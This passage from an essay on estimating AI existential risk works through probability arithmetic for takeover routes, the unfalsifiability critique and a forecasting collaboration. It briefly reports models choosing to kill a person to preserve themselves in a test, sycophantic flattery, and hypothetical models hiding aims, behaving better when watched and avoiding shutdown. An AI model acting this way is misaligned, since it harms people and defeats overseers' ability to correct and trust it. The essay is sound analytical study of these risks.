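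Suppose that 50 of the same 100 futures have a fast takeoff and 50 have a gradual one. All 20 sudden takeovers happen in the fast group, and all 10 gradual losses of control happen in the gradual group. The risk is therefore 40 percent in a fast takeoff and 20 percent in a gradual one, and the total is still 30 percent.

If we learn that a fast takeoff would always go well, we cross out only the 20 takeovers, and the total probability of catastrophe is 12.5 percent, as before. If we learn instead that there will be no fast takeoff, we cross out all 50 fast-takeoff futures, including the 30 that would have gone well. Ten of the remaining 50 end in catastrophe, so the total is 20 percent.

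Writing F for a fast takeoff, the total is:

P(D) = P(F) × P(D given F) + (1 − P(F)) × P(D given not F)

If evidence affects the risk only by changing the probability of a fast takeoff, P(F), the total changes by the change in P(F) times (P(D given F) − P(D given not F)). If that difference is 0.2, lowering P(F) from 50 to 20 percent lowers the total by 0.3 × 0.2, or six points, from 30 to 24 percent.

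The total stays the same only if both kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a slow takeoff to end almost as badly as a fast one. If the risks were 95 percent for a fast takeoff and 90 percent for a slow one, the same evidence would lower the total from 92.5 to 91 percent. Their position is consistent, but anyone who rejects their argument about slow takeoffs can't justify such a small change.

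If a gradual takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one, evidence against a fast takeoff should make people more worried. With a 20 percent risk in a fast takeoff and 30 percent in a gradual one, lowering P(F) from 50 to 20 percent raises the total risk from 25 to 28 percent. Someone might think gradual takeoff is more dangerous because a single company with a long lead would have time to stop and fix its systems, as the company does in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, while a dozen evenly matched rivals would not. Christiano and most others who have written about takeoff speed think a fast takeoff would be worse.

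The estimate may need more than two kinds of takeoff. Suppose someone gives a sudden leap by one system a 20 percent chance, a fast but continuous takeoff inside AI companies 30 percent, and a gradual takeoff 50 percent, and puts the risk in these scenarios at 50, 40 and 20 percent, respectively. The total risk is 32 percent. Evidence then lowers the chance of a sudden leap to 5 percent and raises that of a fast but continuous takeoff to 45 percent. The total falls only to 30.5 percent, because the fast but continuous takeoff is nearly as dangerous. The evidence up to late 2026 looks more like this than a shift toward the slowest scenarios, so the loss of support for the "brain in a box" story should not by itself reassure people very much.

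All of this assumes that the risk within each kind of takeoff stays the same, but sometimes the events that change P(F) change that risk too. Suppose P(F) falls from 50 to 20 percent. If people also see safety methods carry over well from one generation of AI to the next, they may lower their estimate of the risk in a gradual takeoff from 20 to 15 percent. The total then falls to 20 percent instead of 24. If they instead see companies leaving known faults in place and raise that estimate to 30 percent, the total rises to 32 percent, higher than before P(F) fell. Either revision can be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

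### Routes that share a premise

Ruling out one route can also make another less likely if both need the same thing to be true. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems will have bad aims that people cannot detect. If they do, a sudden takeover and a slow spread of influence-seeking systems each have an independent 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they don't, neither route can cause one. Each route has a 20 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32 percent.

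If someone now learns that no sudden takeover will happen, the total falls to (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 15 percent, by the formula for ruling out a route. All of that comes from influence-seeking systems, whose probability has fallen from 20 percent to 15 percent even though nobody has found a flaw specific to that story.

Undetectable bad aims occur in 50 of the 100 futures, and 20 of those 50 contain a sudden takeover. Removing those 20 leaves 80 futures, 30 of which have undetectable bad aims. The probability of the shared premise therefore falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, and 40 percent of that is 15 percent.

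The new total depends on why someone rules out the takeover. If they rule it out because of a limit on how quickly anybody can build chips, they have learned nothing about whether AI systems hide bad aims. The shared premise therefore stays at 50 percent, the probability for influence-seeking systems stays at 20 percent, and the new total is 20 percent instead of 15.

The total probability after one route is ruled out therefore depends heavily on how the two routes are related. In each row of this table, routes A and B both start at 20 percent, and someone learns only that A will not happen.

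| Relation between the routes | Total at first | Total afterwards, all from B |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot both happen | 40% | 25% |
| They are independent | 36% | 20% |
| They share the premise described above | 32% | 15% |
| B happens only if A does | 20% | 0% |

A longer list does not remove the problem. If five routes all depend on the same premise, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each route has an independent 40 percent chance when the premise is true, the total probability is about 46 percent. Adding more routes could bring the total closer to 50 percent but not above it. If four of the five routes then fail, the probability of the last one should fall from 20 percent to less than 5 percent, because so many failures suggest that the premise was false. Someone who left it at 20 percent because nobody had refuted that route would overestimate its probability more than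 fourfold.

Evidence about a premise that all the routes share affects the total even more. Halving that premise's probability halves the total, however many routes there are. In the AI risk case, every route requires somebody to build very capable AI, but only some require misalignment.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general form of such a mixture, in which disaster happens if two conditions both hold or if a third one does. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, people have a 40 percent chance of failing to stop it if it is, and gradual disempowerment by obedient AI has an independent 10 percent chance. The chance of avoiding both routes is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent. Halving the chance of misalignment lowers the total to 19 percent, and eliminating misalignment lowers it to 10 percent. The remaining risk could be higher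 than 10 percent if reliable AI made people more willing to hand over their decisions, but then the two routes would not be independent.

People often have a rough estimate for each route but don't know how the routes are related. Even so, the Fréchet bounds limit the total probability. The chance of at least one route is no lower than the chance of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of all the routes' chances, capped at 100 percent. For two routes at 20 and 10 percent, the total is between 20 and 30 percent. If someone rules out the 20 percent route, the total is between zero and 12.5 percent.

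The range widens quickly as the list grows. Five routes at 10 percent each give a total between 10 and 50 percent, depending on how much they overlap, and ruling out one of them leaves a total between zero and about 44 percent. So readers need to know how the routes overlap, as well as how probable each one is, to judge how much the failure of one should reassure them.

### Routes that nobody has described

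Any list of routes may be incomplete, so a careful estimate includes a catch-all, the probability set aside for routes that nobody has described yet. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeover 20 percent and the catch-all 5 percent, for a total of 25 percent. If they rule out the takeover, the catch-all rises to 5/80, or 6.25 percent, which is the new total.

A month later, somebody publishes a convincing account of a new route. That route was possible all along, and the catch-all was there to cover it, so its probability should come out of the catch-all's 6.25 points. If it gets 4 of them, 2.25 remain for whatever is still undescribed, and the total does not change. Giving the new route 15 or 20 percent instead would wrongly bring the total back to about 25.

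There are two legitimate ways back to 25 percent. One is strong new evidence. The odds of catastrophe are 1 to 15 at 6.25 percent and 1 to 3 at 25 percent, so the evidence would have to be five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A well-told story is weaker evidence than that, because people can also tell good stories about things that never happen.

The other is to admit that the first estimate was too low. For the total to be 25 percent after ruling out the takeover, the catch-all should have been 20 percent from the start. But then the original total should have been 40 percent, so ruling out the takeover still lowers it to 25 percent.

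Philosophers of science have studied the similar problem of how to assign a probability to a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes carry it in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five test positive. That result is over three million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, but even in a careless kitchen the chance is only about 3 in 10,000. So she thinks of another explanation, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she would have given all three explanations equal probability beforehand, contamination is now more than 3,000 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

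On this account, the new explanation takes its probability from the catch-all, the possibility that none of the explanations considered so far is right. The inspector keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two old explanations the same. She then asks what probability the new one should have had before the tests and how well it fits the results she already has, so old evidence can support a new explanation.

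This helps defenders of the later routes. Oil states were ignoring their citizens, and workers' share of income was falling, long before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment. Someone who had never connected those facts with AI could reasonably raise their estimate after reading the argument and seeing the connection, even though nothing in the world had changed.

The inspector, however, needed a third explanation because her results were almost impossible under the two she had. When a route to AI catastrophe fails, the hypothesis that there will be no catastrophe still fits the evidence well, so the failure is no reason to expect that another route must exist.

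### How large the catch-all should be

The philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed a catch-all hypothesis in 1970, thought nobody should assign it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, because no theory specifies what it contains. They accept that people can then compare only the listed possibilities. For example, someone could say that a sudden takeover is twice as likely as gradual disempowerment, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

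Dung sees the same difficulty with lists of ways to survive. He argues that adding an "everything else" story makes such a list logically complete, but that people cannot estimate that story's probability without a concrete idea of what it might include.

The warning is fair, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs some estimate of the total, and leaving out the catch-all has the same effect as setting it to zero. Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise number or no number. If the catch-all is between 2 and 10 percent, ruling out a separate route that had been assigned 20 percent leaves a total between 2.5 and 12.5 percent.

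The philosopher John Earman pointed out a further problem with a fixed catch-all. If every new idea takes its share from the same reserve, later ideas get less and less. Starting from 5 percent, with each new route taking half of what is left, the first gets 2.5 percent and the tenth gets about 0.005 percent. The tenth might be the most plausible, yet it would start with what Earman called "not much of a fighting chance". Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never saying how large the reserve is. People who do use a number can avoid it by treating the catch-all as an estimate they may have to correct.

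In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask what scientists should believe about the number of alternatives to a theory, and how new evidence should change those beliefs. For AI risk, one relevant kind of evidence is what happens when people look for new routes.

Suppose someone thinks there are either few undescribed routes, with a combined risk of 2 percent, or many, with a combined risk of 10 percent. They consider these equally likely, so their catch-all estimate is 6 percent. Researchers then search for a year. They have a 30 percent chance of finding a plausible new route if there are few and a 90 percent chance if there are many. If the researchers find one, the probability for all routes missing from the original list, including the new one, should rise from 6 to 8 percent. If they find nothing, it should fall to 3 percent.

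The rise nearly disappears if the researchers would have found something plausible anyway. If their chance of finding a plausible route is 80 percent when few routes exist and 90 percent when many do, a discovery raises the estimate only from 6 to about 6.2 percent. Researchers who are paid to look for possible disasters will usually find plausible ones, so a steady supply of new stories about AI catastrophe is weak evidence that the catch-all was too small, unless others examine the stories and still find them plausible.

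### When a new idea changes the old estimates

A new route does not always come out of the catch-all. Sometimes it shows that futures someone had counted as safe are not safe.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways of becoming aware of more possibilities, which they call expansion and refinement. In their example, someone going to the cinema knows that the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. Expansion adds a possibility, as when the person realizes that the film might be a drama. Refinement divides the existing possibilities more finely, as when the person realizes that the language might be easy or difficult.

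Gradual disempowerment largely refines an outcome that many people had counted as good, "AI does what it is told." Kulveit and colleagues divide that outcome into futures in which people keep control of their institutions and futures in which they don't.

The person in the earlier example gave a sudden takeover 20 percent and the catch-all 5 percent. After they rule out the takeover, 80 of the original 100 futures remain, 5 catastrophic and 75 safe. Suppose that obedient AI does nearly all the work in 40 of the safe ones. After reading about gradual disempowerment, the person decides that people would permanently lose control in 4 of those 40. Nine of the 80 futures now end in catastrophe, so the total rises from 6.25 to 11.25 percent.

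This increase is legitimate, but the person has to apply the same correction to the earlier estimate. Those four futures were also among the original 100, so the first total should have been 29 percent, not 25. The risk therefore fell from 29 percent to 11.25 when the takeover story failed. Comparing the uncorrected 25 with the corrected 11.25 would understate the fall.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a general rule that a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow a version of this rule, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that it often fails. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not considered. This new possibility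 should make an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

Learning about gradual disempowerment could also change how someone compares two older routes, though no formula determines by how much. If they come to think that companies and governments will hand over control willingly, they may find it less likely that an AI would need to seize power by force and more likely that influence-seeking systems would be given it.

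Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a two-stage process in which people first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to the new possibilities. He thinks a proper rule for the second stage requires a theory of the first. Someone estimating AI risk should therefore settle the list of possible routes before assigning probabilities, and use the same list for the estimates before and after a route loses support.

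Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all always makes sense, since a person would need to grasp the full set of possibilities to know what "everything else" covers. This seems less of a problem for AI risk than for physics, because people could recognize "an existential catastrophe from AI that happens in some way not on this list" if it happened, even though nobody can describe it in advance.

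New ways of surviving should change the total probability just as new ways of failing do. When Dung suggested that many misaligned AIs might keep one another in check, he reclassified some catastrophic futures as safe. Someone who revises their estimate for new dangers but not for new safeguards will grow steadily more worried, whatever the actual risk.

### Two opposite mistakes

People can go wrong by keeping the total fixed out of habit, or by subtracting a route without asking where its probability goes.

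The person described earlier, who puts the risk at 20 percent, mostly from a sudden takeover, might give a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance and think half of all fast takeoffs would end in catastrophe. That accounts for 15 of the 20 points. The other 5 come from the 70 percent chance of a gradual takeoff, which implies that about one in fourteen gradual takeoffs, or about 7 percent, would end in catastrophe. If this person becomes certain that takeoff will be gradual, their total should fall to that 7 percent.

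Someone who put the total probability at 20 percent could keep that figure only by nearly tripling their estimate of the danger in a gradual takeoff. That would mean their original total was also too low.

Plain subtraction would take them from 20 percent to 5, close to the right answer. The error is much larger when a gradual takeoff is itself dangerous. In the earlier example, with 50 fast takeoffs and 50 gradual ones, subtracting the 20 points for sudden takeovers from 30 leaves 10 percent, half the correct figure of 20. The result is too low because the futures that would have had a fast takeoff now have a gradual one, which has its own risks.

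Writing down the risk for each kind of takeoff before the evidence arrives guards against both mistakes. People can also check whether they plan to update consistently, because today's total has to equal the average of the totals they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the risk is 40 percent with a fast takeoff and 20 percent with a gradual one, and next year's evidence is equally likely to lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 50 percent to 20 or raise it to 80. The total would then become 24 or 36 percent, which averages to today's 30. Someone who would go up to 36 if a fast takeoff became more likely, but stay at 30 if it became less likely, expects to be at 33 on average. They should either start at 33 percent or be willing to go below 30 when a fast takeoff becomes less likely.

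## Whether adding routes makes the case harder to refute

Someone can update correctly after one route fails and still be about as worried as before. Critics of the AI risk case think this happens suspiciously often, and they doubt that a belief was ever based on observation if it survives every observation. Defenders answer that a danger with several possible causes should remain when one of them is ruled out.

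### The charge that nothing counts against the case

Barnett and colleagues make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that the two men foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities friendly, yet always maintain that their theory was compatible with the new evidence. They say such a theory "only ever explains data after the fact", and they consider the method closer to theology than to science.

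They focus on how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the behavior of today's AI. The supplement to the pair's book lists six kinds of bad behavior. One is an Anthropic test in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, and another is an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look like what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives". But they treat friendly behavior as weak evidence of good aims, because companies train models to seem friendly.

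Barnett and colleagues reply that the bad behavior is rare and recognizably human, and that the argument about friendliness could be used against anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison depends on what people believed beforehand. Hardly any coworkers are poisoners, so when one brings in cookies, a plot is still very unlikely. But the dispute about AI is over how often training produces hidden bad aims. Suppose someone puts that chance at 50 percent, and thinks an AI with hidden bad aims would seem friendly in 95 percent of tests, while an AI with good aims would seem friendly in all of them. One friendly test would then lower their estimate of the chance of bad aims only to about 49 percent.

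If bad behavior makes it more probable that an AI has bad aims, friendly behavior has to make it less probable, even if only slightly, and slight changes add up. After 50 independent friendly tests, the chance of bad aims would be about 7 percent. But 50 tests are hardly better than one if the AI hides its aims in all of them for the same reason. So Yudkowsky and Soares can discount friendly behavior without contradiction only if they assume that AIs conceal their aims very reliably. Researchers can test that assumption separately, for example by training models to hide an aim and counting how often they reveal it.

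Yudkowsky and Soares also say they predict endpoints, not pathways. That can be reasonable. Well-tested physics supports the prediction that an ice cube will melt in a warm room, even if no one knows what shape it will have halfway through. But no theory of AI aims has a comparable record. A good theory of an endpoint also usually implies something about the pathway. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth in 2040 can say where telescopes should find it in 2035.

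Barnett and colleagues criticize a theory of misalignment, and their objection would be the same if a sudden takeover were the only route anyone had proposed. It does not affect the argument that people could lose control to obedient AI. They write that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and one of their examples is reward hacking, the starting point of Christiano's account of bad proxies. But they see a huge difference between accepting such risks and concluding that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

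Other critics argue that having many arguments is no merit in itself. SE Gyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, recommends the blogger 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* as a good case for this view. Gyges thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is catchy than because any particular argument persuades them. In Gyges's view, two discoveries should have made them less worried: modern AI needs far too much electricity and computing power to improve itself in somebody's basement, and language models pick up human values fairly easily. Since the believers did not change their position, Gyges infers that they never based it on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move."

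A commenter conceded the point about the basement, but replied that the standard scenario is now closer to *AI 2027*, which still ends in catastrophe if the companies race. To a critic, that reply is moving the goalposts. Some critics explain such replies by saying that people who stop believing in one kind of doom transfer their anxiety to another. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book observed that much about AI had changed since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism had remained stable.

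Stable pessimism could come from ignoring the evidence, but it could also come from correct reasoning about several routes at once.

### Why a broader claim is safer and less informative

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a claim with less content is more probable. "It will rain on Monday" might have a 40 percent chance of being true, and "it will rain on Monday or Tuesday" a 60 percent chance. "It will rain at some point this year" is almost certain, but too vague to plan around. Popper measured a claim's content by how much it rules out. A dry Monday refutes the first claim, but refuting the second requires a dry Tuesday as well. He thought scientists should propose bold claims that rule out a great deal and try hard to refute them, rather than aim for the most probable theory.

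If a sudden takeover is one of three mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance, a person who predicts a sudden takeover has a 10 percent chance of being right, and a person who predicts a catastrophe by any of the three has a 30 percent chance. A critic can refute the first prediction by ruling out one route but has to rule out all three to refute the second. Adding a route therefore makes the case both more probable and harder to refute, because the prediction can come true in one more way.

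Popper's point helps explain a complaint in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on LessWrong. The post calls arguments "bad" when they make long lists of claims, many without evidence, and "weak" when they observe that AI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Almost any argument about the future is open to one complaint or the other, because a detailed argument gives critics many claims to attack, while a vague one is hard to deny but establishes little. The post still puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent, which is high given its criticism of the arguments.

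A claim is also vague if it has no date, since nobody can refute "AI will cause a catastrophe someday" by waiting. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung commits to a deadline of 2100 for a permanent loss of human power, and to four premises. The first is that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by then, and the second is that people will build it if they can. Critics can look for evidence against each premise. A case with many routes could be equally specific if its defenders gave a date and a probability for every route.

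### How evidence can leave the total unchanged

If catastrophe could come by any of several mutually exclusive routes, the probability of a piece of evidence given catastrophe is the average of its probabilities under each route, weighted by how likely each route is. Suppose someone imagines 1,000 equally likely futures, with a sudden takeover in 100, a gradual catastrophe in another 100, and no catastrophe in the other 800. The total risk is 20 percent. They think AI progress up to now would be smooth in 10 percent of the sudden-takeover futures, 90 percent of the gradual-catastrophe futures, and 50 percent of the safe futures. Because the two routes to catastrophe are equally likely, progress is also smooth in 50 percent of the catastrophic futures.

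Progress turns out to be smooth. That leaves 10 futures with a sudden takeover, 90 with a gradual catastrophe and 400 with neither. The chance of a sudden takeover has fallen from 10 percent to 2, and the chance of a gradual catastrophe has risen from 10 percent to 18, so the total is still 20 percent. If progress had come in jumps, the chance would have been 18 percent for a sudden takeover and 2 percent for a gradual catastrophe, which gives the same total.

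The person has made no mistake in giving up most of their belief in one story, believing more strongly in another and remaining just as worried, though from outside this looks like moving the goalposts. But if neither result would have lowered their overall estimate of the risk, the result they saw doesn't support that estimate. They cannot cite smooth progress as a sign that AI is dangerous, because they would have been equally worried without it.

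The total does change if the safe futures fit the evidence better or worse than the catastrophic ones. If progress is smooth in 80 percent of the safe futures, 640 of them remain alongside the same 100 catastrophic ones, and the total falls to about 13.5 percent. If progress had come in jumps, the total would have risen to about 38 percent. A case with several routes can therefore lose support even if no one refutes any of them, whenever people who expect no catastrophe predict events better.

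The weights matter just as much. Suppose someone else also began at 20 percent but gave 18 points to a sudden takeover and only 2 to a gradual catastrophe. They should have expected smooth progress in just 18 percent of their catastrophic futures and, as before, in 50 percent of their safe ones. Out of 1,000 futures, smooth progress would then occur in 18 with a sudden takeover, 18 with a gradual catastrophe and 400 safe ones, so seeing it lowers their probability of catastrophe to about 8 percent. They cannot stay at 20 percent by pointing out that a gradual catastrophe fits the evidence well, because they had thought a gradual catastrophe unlikely.

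The critics' suspicion is fair when people change the weight they give each route after the evidence arrives and do not admit it. Few people published separate probabilities for the different routes in 2014, so it is hard to tell now who did this and who had expected gradual trouble all along. A community's collective view is even harder to check, because if some members expected jumps and others expected smooth progress, the community can quote whoever's theory fits what happened.

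### What each route should lead people to expect

Defenders can reply that the individual routes are not hard to refute, even though the list as a whole is. Different signs would precede a sudden takeover, bad proxies and gradual disempowerment, and the arguments for each route imply what those signs should be.

| Route | What people should expect to see first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
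| Sudden takeover | Research at one company accelerates sharply once AI does nearly all of it, and the company's lead over its rivals grows | AI does nearly all the research, but progress does not accelerate or rivals keep up |
| Bad proxies | Measured results improve while independent checks show the real goal slipping, and better measures help for shorter and shorter periods | AI helps with goals that are hard to measure as much as with easy ones, and repairs to bad measures last |
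| Influence-seeking systems | Models behave better when they know someone is watching, and try to gain access or resources when they think nobody is | Methods that reliably catch models trained to hide an aim find no hidden aims in ordinary models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments depend less on taxes from wages and respond more to AI companies than to voters | Most work is automated, but ownership is broad and large majorities can still force changes on powerful institutions |
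| Accumulating harms | Emergencies involving AI last longer, and each leaves less money and trust for dealing with the next | Institutions recover from successive shocks as quickly as before, or more quickly |

A sign is weaker evidence of danger the more often it would also appear in a safe future. Taxes on wages might shrink just as much in a country where AI makes everyone rich and citizens keep control, so their decline is weak evidence of disempowerment. A model that takes extra computing power whenever it detects no monitoring is stronger evidence, because this would rarely happen if developers had succeeded at alignment.

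Timing is a more serious problem for the defenders' reply. People can check for bad proxies today. A sudden takeover would leave them less time to respond than any other route, and its clearest test comes only when AI does nearly all AI research, perhaps a few months before the takeover itself. This doesn't make a sudden takeover less likely, but people have to judge it mostly by indirect evidence, such as how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it.

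Some evidence would count against several routes at once. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the usual argument with the premise that any superhuman AI system is likely to be directed toward goals, partly because goal-directed systems are valuable to businesses. If companies found that AI without goals of its own worked just as well, a sudden takeover and a slow spread of influence-seeking systems would both become much less likely. Gradual disempowerment would lose less support, because institutions can replace people with AI tools. If AI stalled for thirty years before it could do most jobs, every route would become less likely in that period, and the whole case would have failed a test without anyone having to refute the routes one by one.

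Defenders also dispute the demand for observations. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI is very capable, so its absence today proves little. The commenter added that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, future AI might find it too. This is a good reason to take the possibility of deception seriously, but it does not show how probable deception is. A forecast of near-certain extinction needs evidence about that probability.

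Their last reply is that a risk estimate is not a scientific theory in Popper's sense. A homeowner buying insurance needs to know the chance that a fire, a flood or a burglary will damage the house, not a bold theory that predicts one of them. Governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety have a similar need. This answers Popper's preference for bold claims, but insurers base their estimates on records of millions of houses, and there are no such records of civilizations that built advanced AI. The details also matter when a government chooses which safety measures to fund. A smoke alarm does nothing about floods, and controls on who can use AI to design a virus would do little for citizens whose government no longer needs them.

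### Two groups of forecasters look for a decisive question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find near-term events that would narrow disagreement about AI risk. If the two sides found such an event, they could wait and see whether it happened. The researchers ran the project in April and May 2023 for the Forecasting Research Institute as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds.

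The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were skeptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and two were experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI and included safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize an opponent's view. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

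Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

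Such stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from various fields who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for revealing events, most of which could be checked by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk from AI if it happened, and the organizers calculated what the risk would have to be if it did not. A question was informative if the answer would probably change a person's estimate of the risk a lot. The table gives median answers to six of the questions. The medians do not average out exactly, because the median in each column can come from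 a different person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
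| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 percent or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4 percent a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

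The question about copying and avoiding shutdown did the most to bring the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned participants becoming somewhat less worried if evaluators had not found these abilities by 2030. The skeptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they thought that very unlikely.

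Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would follow alignment researchers, whose opinions would not move the median skeptic at all, and the skeptics would follow other superforecasters. Following experts can be sensible, since an expert who changes position has probably seen something important. But those experts also need some observation to change their minds, and we would still have to identify it.

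Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. The organizers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. The concerned group was divided six to five. Whether or not such a boom came, somebody in that group could say that events had confirmed their fears, and only forecasts by named individuals can prevent this.

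The gap between 20 and 0.12 percent covers only part of the AI risk case. Those estimates were for extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a comfortable but permanent loss of control would not have counted. When the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the skeptics. The groups differed mainly about timing, with the concerned participants putting most of their 40 percent before 2100 and the skeptics spreading their 30 percent over the centuries. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450.

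The two groups' forecasting records do not yet show which one to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined an earlier contest with 169 participants, in which superforecasters and experts had also disagreed about long-term dangers. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might have been better only at short-term questions.

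### Stating the conditional risks in advance

The collaboration suggests a test for anyone with an opinion on AI risk. Before the evidence arrives, they should write down how much of their total risk estimate comes from each route, then choose some events that might happen in the next few years and state what their total would be if each one happened and if it did not. Suppose someone at 20 percent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that evaluators will soon catch a leading model secretly seeking power. If they would raise their estimate to 35 percent if this happened, they have to lower it to 15 percent if it did not, because 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20.

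A person who cannot name any plausible event that would noticeably lower their total estimate may still be right, but their estimate rests on general arguments, and they should stop presenting each new incident as support for it. The same applies to people who dismiss the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to their estimate later rising above 1 percent. Such a person should still be able to say which unlikely event would change their mind.

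The events need exact definitions. "Avoiding shutdown" might mean that a model rents servers from several companies so that copies survive when one company deletes it, or that it breaks into a secured data center and runs there undetected. If a worried person imagined the break-in and a skeptic imagined the rented servers, they would seem to disagree about what the finding meant when they were thinking of different findings. People should also say how they would react to several events together. The collaboration did not ask this, so nobody knows what its participants would conclude if, by 2030, evaluators had found no dangerous abilities, rival companies had stayed close, and cheating by models had become rare.

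One of the collaboration's questions shows how a written forecast can help. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any Millennium Prize problem, or any unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The median concerned participant put the chance at only 10 percent, so a solution would mean that AI had advanced faster in mathematics than they expected. But they also put the risk at 20 percent if AI produced such a solution and about 24 percent if it did not, and the skeptics said that a solution would hardly matter.

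Those were ten-minute forecasts from 2023, and participants may have good reasons to revise them. The question did not cover, for example, how they would react to a solution years before the deadline. But a concerned participant who gave the median answers and then called such a solution a reason for greater alarm would have to explain what had changed since 2023, because the written forecast would make the shift visible.

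## How people misjudge lists of ways to fail

Psychologists have found two opposite errors that matter for any argument that lists many ways to fail. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, but they tend to overestimate it once somebody has described each thing separately.

### Underrating a long list

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of such events. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, gives the odds. In the simple bet, a person wins by drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red. In another, the person wins by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, which happens about 48 percent of the time. In the last, the person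 wins by drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that is 10 percent red, which happens about 52 percent of the time.

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the simple bet, and the simple bet to getting red at least once, choosing the worse odds both times. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little. They warn that people will therefore underestimate how often complex systems such as nuclear reactors break down, since these can fail if any one essential part does.

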